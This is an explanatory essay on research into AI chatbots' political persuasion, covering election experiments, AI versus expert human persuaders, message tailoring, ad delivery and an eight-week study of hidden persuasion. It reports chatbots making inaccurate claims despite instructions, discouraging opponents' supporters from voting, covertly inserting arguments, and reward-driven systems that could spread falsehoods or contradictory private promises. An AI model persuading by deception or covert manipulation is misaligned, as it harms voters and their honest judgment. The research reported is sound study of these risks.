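Unlike a letter, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation changed policy attitudes 41 to 52 percent more than a static AI message did. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one. The advantage in the first paper was only about three points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

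### Conversations about candidates

Most of this research concerns policies, but campaigns usually need to win votes for a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could help do that. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot whom each participant supported and which issue they cared about, and instructed it to be respectful and rely on facts. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

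Lin and colleagues measured candidate preference on a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump. After the conversations, the two groups were 2.9 points apart. The gap was about 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and 1.9 when it was about the candidates' personal qualities.

These gaps overstate what one campaign could achieve, because they combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. If both were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that in policy conversations the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Those numbers compare people's answers before and after the conversation. Someone who starts at 98 out of 100 has far more room to move down than up, so some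 of the change may just be inconsistency in how people use the scale.

Stated vote intention moved by similar amounts. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one. The share for Trump was 2.2 points higher after the pro-Trump chatbot than after the pro-Harris one. The chatbots also had instructions to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. Supporters' estimates of their chance of voting rose by about 2.5 points, while opponents' estimates didn't detectably fall.

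Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows the gap between people who talked with opposing chatbots. For Canada and Poland, it covers only chatbots that were allowed to use facts.

| Election | Participants | Candidate preference (0 to 100) | Stated vote intention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
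| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The Canadian figures also combine the effects of two chatbots. Support for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points after a pro-Carney conversation, and support for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a pro-Poilievre one. These separate changes are closer to what a single campaign could expect.

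The largest effects were on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelics. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those the chatbot urged to vote yes ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those it urged to vote no. Compared with control groups, strong opponents who heard the case for the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive, and strong supporters who heard the case against it ended up 5.6 points less supportive. These groups were small, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

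The differences probably arose from how much people already knew. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, but few had probably thought much about psychedelics regulation. If so, chatbots should be most useful in primaries, ballot measures and contests like Wisconsin's Supreme Court race. The campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues studied fit this pattern. In 2020, they had larger effects in down-ballot races than in the presidential race.

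Lin and colleagues questioned the American participants again more than a month later, and 84 percent took part. About a third of the change in candidate preference remained. This estimate is based on how closely each person's later change tracked their immediate one. That method is more sensitive but no longer relies purely on random assignment. A direct comparison of the two groups found that 26 percent of the original gap remained, or about three-quarters of a point, which could have been due to chance. On vote intention, Harris still had a 3.0-point advantage among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, but no difference in support for Trump remained.

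### Accuracy by side

Chatbots for right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims than their opponents' chatbots in the United States, Poland and Canada. Lin and colleagues had an AI model with web access rate the accuracy of statements from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one, and the gap was about 6 points in Poland and 3 in Canada. Twelve other language models also made less accurate claims for Trump than for Harris when they answered participants' opening messages.

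The rating model agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. A politically balanced panel of laypeople also tended to accept its ratings. But the scores reflect one-sidedness as well as falsehood. The model gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, partly because it was "subjective and heavily biased", and 0 to one praising Trump's integrity. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the chatbots praised their candidates rather than factual errors.

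Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the models distorted facts despite instructions to stay factual. Using approved source material, as Convos does, would help, but that material can be misleading too.

### AI against trained persuaders

A campaign with human texters also needs to know whether an AI would do their job better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, texted with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

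| Persuader | Effect on policy attitudes (points) | Lead of unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They also had good reason to try hard, because they earned more the closer they came to the AI's results, and the best performer won £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward they made about 50 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only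 a point, which could have been chance.

The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write shorter messages and respond more slowly. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

That restricted version is probably the better guide to campaign texting, because few voters will read a 294-word text. A campaign's AI-written texts might therefore be about as persuasive as a champion debater's, but not more. This would still be a large advantage, since a campaign can't hire thousands of champion debaters to text voters at the same time.

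The comparison puts some people at a disadvantage. Canvassers usually speak with people, so they can't use their voice and manner when they have to type. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so humans couldn't reuse prepared answers as a campaign's texters might.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

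### Chatbots and campaign ads

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign ads because campaigns spend much of their money on ads. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, on a $15 minimum wage and on in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Their main outcome was the share of people who supported the chatbot's side afterward.

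On tuition, conversations raised that share by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a video ad of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, conversations produced a 13.6-point shift. A technical fault stopped the ad from playing, so Chen, Kalla and Le estimated its effect at 5.9 points from the results of an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants.

The chatbots had much more time to make their case than an ad does, with a typical conversation lasting seven turns and including over 600 words from the chatbot. An ad can also reach people who would never agree to such a conversation. These percentages aren't comparable with the points Hackenburg and colleagues report, because a person who moves from neutral to slight agreement counts as a full convert in the percentages but adds only the distance they moved on the scale to the points.

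In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. Newer models have replaced most of these, and the averages have wide margins of error. But the order was similar on both issues, so the choice of model could matter to a campaign.

### Whether more claims mean more persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI's advantage comes mainly from the number of relevant claims it can supply. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also thought the slowed AI made weaker arguments and taught them less. Their sense that it understood them fell too, but only by about half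 as much.

Lin and colleagues also found support for this account. When they told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in candidate preference between opposing sides fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

Both experiments changed more than the number of claims. Slowing the AI also cut most of its words and gave people more time to think of objections. Chen, Kalla and Le argue that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at arguing in general.

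Their own results are the best evidence against a simple version of the account. They told half of the chatbots to persuade with information, using the prompt that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but this made no difference overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points, while GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive.

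These findings may be easier to reconcile than they look. Citing sources is different from making many claims, and GPT-5 may have already used plenty of facts without the prompt. Calls to action, such as asking people to sign a petition, had the strongest association with persuasion in Chen, Kalla and Le's analysis. But a chatbot may mostly suggest action to people it has already persuaded, in which case the persuasion would have led to the call to action.

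If more claims do persuade people, it could be because each claim adds a little, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues' data can't show which of these explanations is correct. The answer matters to campaigns because, if one well-chosen argument accounts for most of the effect, a short message could be nearly as effective as a long conversation.

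Claims apparently don't have to be true to persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A system rewarded for changing survey answers would therefore face little penalty for making false claims, as Fung and Lessig feared with Clogger.

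Phone calls limit how many claims an AI can make because speech is slow. Reading one of the AI's 294-word messages aloud would take about two minutes. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked by phone with AI agents that tried to change their political views. The agents all had the same instructions, but some sounded male and others female. The voices were equally persuasive overall, though female-sounding ones did worse when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. This suggests that a system choosing voices by their results could learn to follow gender stereotypes without being told to. The comparison doesn't establish whether calls work better than texts.

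### From opinions to actions

Campaigns want to change people's actions as well as their attitudes. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults, and conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a control group, people who talked with the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

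How much an approach changed people's attitudes had almost no correlation with how much it increased signing (0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions). Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine all the others raised it by 23.7 points.

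The low correlation doesn't rule out a moderate relationship, because all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing and random error could hide one. In a more informative, though exploratory, analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who did. Getting supporters to act seems to be a different task from converting opponents.

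The AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £820,000 for the same charity. Compared with a nonpolitical chat, talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

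### Effects a campaign could use

The large effects on policy attitudes are most useful in ballot measure campaigns, where people vote on the policy itself. They help a candidate's campaign less, because someone can come to agree with a candidate about the minimum wage and still vote for the opponent. Candidate preference and stated vote intention are the best measures of whether messages help a candidate. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. At those rates, 1,000 completed conversations would add about 21 intended votes for Harris or 14 for Trump, some of which would disappear before election day.

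A campaign could limit that loss by holding the conversations late in the race or repeating them, but repetition may not help much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI worked arguments about a basic income into people's chats for eight weeks. This shifted their intended votes on the policy by an estimated one point, which could have been due to chance.

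Donations and sign-ups are easier to use because the campaign receives the money or the email address immediately, so it doesn't matter if the person's enthusiasm fades by the following month. They also suit an optimizing system better than votes do, because the software can observe each donation and use it as the reward without a survey. The experimental results may be too optimistic, since giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than giving one's own money. But a campaign could test this quickly by randomly assigning its existing supporters to an AI conversation or its usual fundraising text and comparing how much each group gives.

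## What targeting and tailoring add

The effects described so far are averages over everyone who received a message. A campaign might do better by treating people differently. *Who Do Parties Target* examined 2.5 million Facebook and Instagram ads from 113 national elections in 95 countries between 2020 and 2022 and found that digital targeting had become nearly universal.

The word "microtargeting" covers three separate campaign decisions: whom to contact, which ready-made message to send them, and whether to rewrite a message for a particular person. Language models have made rewriting very cheap, but they have helped less with the other two decisions, which depend on knowing how different people respond.

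### The gain from matching

The gain from matching messages to people is the average effect when each group gets the message that works best on it, minus the average effect when everyone gets the best single message. Suppose a campaign has two messages, and voters are split evenly between group 1 and group 2. The table shows how many points each message adds to the candidate's support in each group.

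| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Message B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Best message for each group | 3 (A) | 2 (B) | 2.5 |

If the campaign sends everyone the same message, it should choose A, which gives 2.0 points. If it sends A to group 1 and B to group 2, it gets 2.5 points, and the extra half point comes entirely from group 2.

Matching messages to groups helps only if the best message differs between groups. If B moved groups 1 and 2 by 2 and 0.5 points, group 1 would still be much easier to persuade, but A would be the best message for both, so matching would add nothing. The campaign could still use the difference to choose whom to contact. If it had only message A and enough money to reach half the voters, it would move the people it contacted by 3 points if it chose group 1 and by an average of 2 if it chose at random. That 1-point gain is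 twice what matching adds in the original example.

The campaign has to estimate these numbers. Say it surveys 2,500 people in an evenly split electorate, with 625 people in each group seeing each message. The measured difference between the messages within a group then has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is larger than either true difference. The campaign will choose the right message about 76 percent of the time for group 1 and about 64 percent of the time for group 2. On average, its matched messages will move people by 2.08 points, hardly more than A would achieve alone.

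With the same 2,500 people, a campaign looking for a single message would also make mistakes, picking A only 60 percent of the time and averaging 1.80 points. So matching still helps, but by 0.28 points instead of 0.5.

The survey will also tend to exaggerate the gain. If A and B worked equally well on everyone, picking the higher scorer in each group would still appear to beat the best single message by about a third of a point, just by chance. This is the winner's curse again, and dividing voters more finely makes it worse because each group contains fewer people. To find out whether its matching works, a campaign has to test it on new people.

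Matching messages to people on a hunch is even riskier. *Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing* used data from 18,288 customers who were randomly sent a message about retirement saving that stressed either losses or gains. Sending everyone the loss message would have led an estimated 829 to save more. Sending women the loss message and men the gain message would have led an estimated 783 to save more, slightly fewer than the 791 who did under random assignment. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the results don't support matching by gender.

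### Matching ready-made ads

The best-known test of matching ads to people is *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues. According to MIT News, more than 23,000 people in 2022 either watched one of many video ads or received only basic information about a policy. Some of the ads were about the U.S. Citizenship Act, an immigration bill, and the others were about a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on a person with given characteristics.

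They then tested the model's choices on more than 5,000 other people. Some saw the ad the model picked for them, some the ad that had done best overall, and some a random ad, while a control group again received only basic information. The matched ads were about 70 percent more persuasive than the best single ad. This is a large advantage, since perfect matching in the worked example improves on the best single message by only 25 percent.

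Matching on one characteristic, such as party, did as well as matching on several. On that basis, David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", according to MIT News. Estimation error may partly explain the result, because each added characteristic splits the test data into smaller groups, and the extra errors can cancel out the gains from finer targeting.

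The Decoder reports that EU rules have required explicit consent for political targeting since October 2025. If one characteristic is enough for effective targeting, such limits on personal data may reduce campaigns' persuasive power only slightly. A campaign that knows only which party someone supports may already have most of the information it can use.

The advantage depended heavily on the issue. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, matched ads on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad. Since the overall advantage was about 70 percent, it must have been much smaller on basic income. In a second experiment, the researchers could also choose which policy each person saw an ad about. These matched ads did no better than the best single ad, though they clearly beat untested ads.

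### Rewriting messages with AI

Tappin and colleagues matched people with existing ads. A language model can instead write a new message for each person. Two papers from 2024 reached different conclusions about whether this helps.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four policy issues. Some participants read a message tailored to facts they had just given about themselves, such as their age, religion and party. Others read a message tailored to the wrong facts, and a third group read a generic message written without personal information. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message shifted participants' views compared with a control group.

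| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Tailored to wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Overall, the gap between tailored and generic messages could have been due to chance, but on China and NATO the tailored messages were reliably worse. GPT-4's messages did about as well when based on one fact about a person as when based on nine.

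*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a system able to personalize has strictly more options than one that can't, and argues that researchers should ask which kind of tailoring works best and by how much. Similarly, the gain in the matching formula can never be negative, because a campaign can always send everyone the same message. But GPT-4 was told to tailor without any data on what had worked, so it had to guess what would appeal to, say, a religious Democrat in their fifties, and a wrong guess could make the message worse despite the extra information.

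Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have tailored its messages poorly, either because it was wrong about what such people believe or because it relied on a stereotype of them. Language models used to simulate voters also stereotype people when they exaggerate the differences between groups. A third possibility is that the best arguments for a policy appeal to nearly everyone, which would leave little for tailoring to add. A closed-loop system could learn to stop tailoring where it did harm, but only if its measurements were precise enough to detect the harm.

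Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested fitting political messages to people's personalities, the method that made the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica notorious after 2016. They focused on openness to experience, a preference for novelty over the familiar. In two studies, British participants rated how persuasive they found ten real Facebook ads. Participants gave higher ratings to ads whose style more closely matched their own level of openness.

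Simchon and colleagues then had AI models rewrite ads to suit people high or low in openness. Matching an ad to a person's openness had less than half as much effect with ChatGPT's versions as with the real ads, and the effect with GPT-3's versions was not quite statistically significant. The researchers still concluded that campaigns could automate this kind of persuasion.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Simchon and colleagues found that messages that fit a person well did better than messages that fit badly. Hackenburg and Margetts also found that correct tailoring did somewhat better than wrong tailoring, although that difference could have been due to chance. They added a good generic message to the comparison, and it did at least as well as the tailored ones. A campaign needs that comparison because it would otherwise send a generic message.

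The papers also measured different things. Hackenburg and Margetts asked people where they stood on the policy, while Simchon and colleagues asked how persuasive an ad was. Simchon and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. They estimate that better matching would persuade an additional 2,490 people out of every 100,000, but this counts people whose rating of the ad would rise above the middle of a five-point scale, and many of them might not change their vote.

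Choosing a good ad probably matters more than personalizing it. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reanalyzed data from a study of personalized ads and found that the differences between ads were far larger than the effect of personalizing any one of them. Stafford suspects that campaign staff often choose ads that appeal to people like themselves.

### Later tests of AI tailoring

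Argyle and colleagues compared tailored and generic messages in two experiments in May 2024, with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on what teachers may discuss in class. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. Tailored messages did no better than generic ones. All the approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, except for one interview-style conversation that failed to move them on immigration. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points, so a large benefit from this sort of tailoring is unlikely. They could not reliably detect a benefit as small as the half point in the worked example.

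Their analysis of the texts suggests why tailoring did so little. They had an AI model reduce each message to its main argument and found that the tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments. GPT-4 had changed only the presentation. Tailoring helps only when different people need different messages, so rewording the same argument can add less. A system might gain more by choosing a different argument for each person, or by using information that is harder to get than age and party.

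The most widely cited evidence for AI tailoring has recently weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human without it. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

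The 81.2 percent includes both the benefit of personal information and the benefit of debating GPT-4 instead of a person, though readers often attribute it all to the information. GPT-4 without the information had odds 21.9 percent higher than a human's. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the information itself raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 percent. The original paper reported that difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* saying that they had made a calculation error and that the difference was not significant (P = 0.07). The plausible range runs from a 2.9 percent decrease to a 127.6 percent increase, so tailoring may have helped a lot or not at all. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the 81.2 percent as the effect of personalization and described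 a consensus that personalization is decisive.

Researchers don't agree on how much personalization adds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a large study, put the average gain at only 0.43 points. Campaigns may gain even less, because participants in such experiments describe themselves, while a campaign often has to infer a voter's religion or views from commercial data. Hackenburg and Margetts found that when the information was wrong, tailored messages were only half as persuasive as generic ones.

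A British experiment based its messages on measured preferences rather than a model's predictions. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (2025), Sorace, Robinson and colleagues had people choose between pairs of climate messages that combined different policies and ways of presenting them. From those choices they built one message out of the most popular elements, and a model that assembled a message for each individual. The popular message raised support for net zero policies from 42 percent to about 52 percent. The individual messages did better than the popular one only among people who already favored climate action.

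Nearly all of these results are consistent with AI tailoring adding about half a point. But most of them come from GPT-4, and newer models may be better at working out what matters to a person. A chatbot can also ask the person directly, which no experiment based on a list of demographic facts has tested.

### How ad platforms choose recipients

A campaign that advertises on Facebook doesn't fully control who sees its ads. It defines an audience and sets a budget. Then, whenever someone in that audience is about to see an ad, Facebook runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach them. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook also weighs its estimates of how likely the person is to respond and how good the ad is.

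Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, spent about $13,700 on political ads to find out how Facebook's ad delivery affects campaigns. Facebook tells advertisers where their viewers live but not which party they support. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of Democrats from one part of the state and Republicans from another, so that a viewer's location showed their party. They also built an audience with the regions swapped, in case location itself made a difference.

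With identical settings, Facebook delivered Democratic ads to an audience that was over 65 percent Democratic and Republican ads to one that was under 40 percent Democratic. The audience for neutral ads about voting was 47 percent Democratic. Reaching the other side also cost more. When aimed at conservative users, an ad supporting Bernie Sanders cost $15.39 per 1,000 views, and one supporting Donald Trump cost $10.98. On the first day, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 of these users and the Trump ad reached 7,588.

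Users might have caused this themselves by ignoring ads they disliked. To check, Ali and colleagues ran three ads that looked the same to users and took anyone who clicked to the same voting information page. But they served Facebook's software a copy of Trump's website for one ad, a copy of Sanders's for another and a neutral page for the third. The ads still went to different audiences at different prices, so the platform must have made part of the decision before any user reacted.

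These results come from a small number of ads in 2019, and the pattern didn't appear when the researchers targeted people who had donated to campaigns. But a much larger study points in the same direction. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) analyzed over 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from the 2024 European elections, looking at ads that didn't target either gender. After they adjusted for content, timing and the ages targeted, the gap between men's and women's share of views was 6.2 points wider for populist parties' ads than for others, or about three more men among every 100 viewers. The data are observational, so an unmeasured feature of the ads could explain part of this difference.

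As of 2026, advertisers still set the audience, schedule and budget, while the algorithm decided which users saw the ads, according to Bär and colleagues. The platform therefore automates part of the targeting, even for a campaign that does none itself. Ali and colleagues point out that a broad audience gives the platform more influence, because the algorithm has more people to choose from.

An AI system that writes ads could use this by uploading fifty versions of an ad for one broad audience and letting the platform find the people likely to respond to each. The campaign would get a form of matching without holding any personal data. But the platform would match on predicted engagement, and people may engage most with ads for candidates they already support.

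The same process can mislead a system that learns from the results. If one ad gets twice as many clicks as another, it may be the better ad, or the platform may have shown it to friendlier people. The campaign needs random assignment to tell these apart, and ordinary ad delivery doesn't provide it.

### Whether small gains make targeting harmless

If matching and tailoring usually add half a point or less, targeting is probably too weak to change the result of most races, but it could decide a very close one. Among 200,000 people who read a campaign's messages, half a point is 1,000 votes. If those votes would otherwise have gone to the opponent, the margin changes by 2,000. That would not have changed the result in Wisconsin, where Chris Taylor won by 20 points.

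Targeting can also reduce support for the other side, an effect that the average gain does little to measure. Sorace and colleagues found that support for climate protection fell more among people shown messages they were predicted to dislike than it rose among people shown messages they were predicted to like. An opponent of climate policy could show drivers only the fuel tax and homeowners only the boiler ban. Each ad could be accurate, and the campaign would not need to persuade anyone of an alternative. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes that studies reporting only average effects can miss effects on the groups a campaign targeted.

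A more serious problem is that a campaign can privately make incompatible promises to different groups. Suppose that in the worked example message A promises commuters a wider highway and message B promises the people living beside it that the road will stay as it is. Sent privately to the right groups, the two messages gain the candidate 2.5 points on average. If everyone sees both and the contradiction loses the candidate a point with each group, the average falls to 1.5, below the 2.0 the campaign would get by making one promise publicly.

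Such a contradiction can arise without anyone planning it. When a system is rewarded separately for each voter, its reward doesn't depend on whether its messages to different voters agree. A chatbot that works from approved material can do a milder version by stressing the half of a position that each voter will like. If the candidate's website lists support for both new housing and "neighborhood character", a renter and a homeowner could each end up certain that the candidate agrees with them.

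Politicians told different audiences different things long before AI, and they often got caught. Voters can still share screenshots, and reporters can sign up for a campaign's texts. But one screenshot doesn't show what the campaign told everyone else, and text conversations have no public library like the one Facebook keeps for political ads. Ellen Weintraub, then chair of the US Federal Election Commission, argued in 2019 for limits on narrow targeting so that "a broad public can hear the speech and respond", as Ali and colleagues recount. When a campaign talks to each voter individually, almost no one else can hear what it says.

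Even promises that don't conflict can leave voters with different ideas of what they elected. A German government development agency warns, in a report quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, that microtargeting can "distort political mandates" by stressing whatever each voter cares about instead of the party's actual priorities. Fung and Lessig had the same worry about Clogger, and it applies even if the messages aren't very persuasive.

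Telling people that a message targets them doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that people rated personality-matched ads as more persuasive whether or not a pop-up warned them (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). A warning also doesn't show voters what the campaign promised others, so a commuter wouldn't see what it promised people who live beside the highway. The campaign's system holds a record of every message, so an auditor with access to it could search for conflicting promises, perhaps using another language model. Without that access, outsiders have to rely on voters comparing the messages they received.

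## How much persuasion reaches a real electorate

Nobody pays voters for their attention, as researchers pay participants in experiments, and most voters ignore most of what campaigns send. To get from an experimental result to votes, a campaign has to multiply several numbers:

extra votes = people contacted × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts × share that survives the other side's messages

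A typical experiment measures how much a chatbot persuades the people who talk to it and sets the other factors at their most favorable values. Every participant engages, the survey comes right after the conversation, and no opponent responds. The effect on a real electorate is the product of all these factors, so one very small factor keeps the total small. If 1 percent of people engage, doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness gains a campaign no more than raising engagement to 2 percent.

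*A framework to assess the persuasion risks large language model chatbots pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2026) separates receiving a message from accepting it, and its cost estimates include getting people's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports those estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. The chatbot is cheaper, but by much less than the low cost of running an AI conversation would suggest. In *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025), the disinformation researcher Ethan Porter says that outside experiments it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots."

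### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a 2026 paper by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, measured how often persuasion reached people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The study paid participants but asked a lot of them, since they had to use an unfamiliar chatbot for three months.

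After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fit naturally. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used it without them, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

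The table shows how far each approach moved people toward the side the chatbot argued for. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitudes, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month, treated as a ballot measure | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

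The 1-point shift could have been due to chance. The 21-point figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted neutral answers as votes against, so even a slight move from neutral could count as a gained vote.

One reason for the tenfold gap is that 40 percent of the people with the persuasive version never encountered its topic, basic income. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. They expected nearly everyone to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent. Even then, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

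But low exposure doesn't explain most of the gap. Among people who heard the arguments because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also much shorter, with about 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People who got more of these brief mentions weren't more persuaded.

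Some of the effect had probably faded too, since the open conversation came moments before the survey and the hidden arguments were often weeks old. Among people whose chats had given the assistant an opening for such an argument in the final 24 hours, the estimate rose to 0.14. That group wasn't random, because membership depended on what people talked about. A side test gives firmer evidence on fading. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which took a favorable view of it for half of them. Hearing the favorable view moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. At that rate, a conversation in mid-October would keep more than half its effect until election day.

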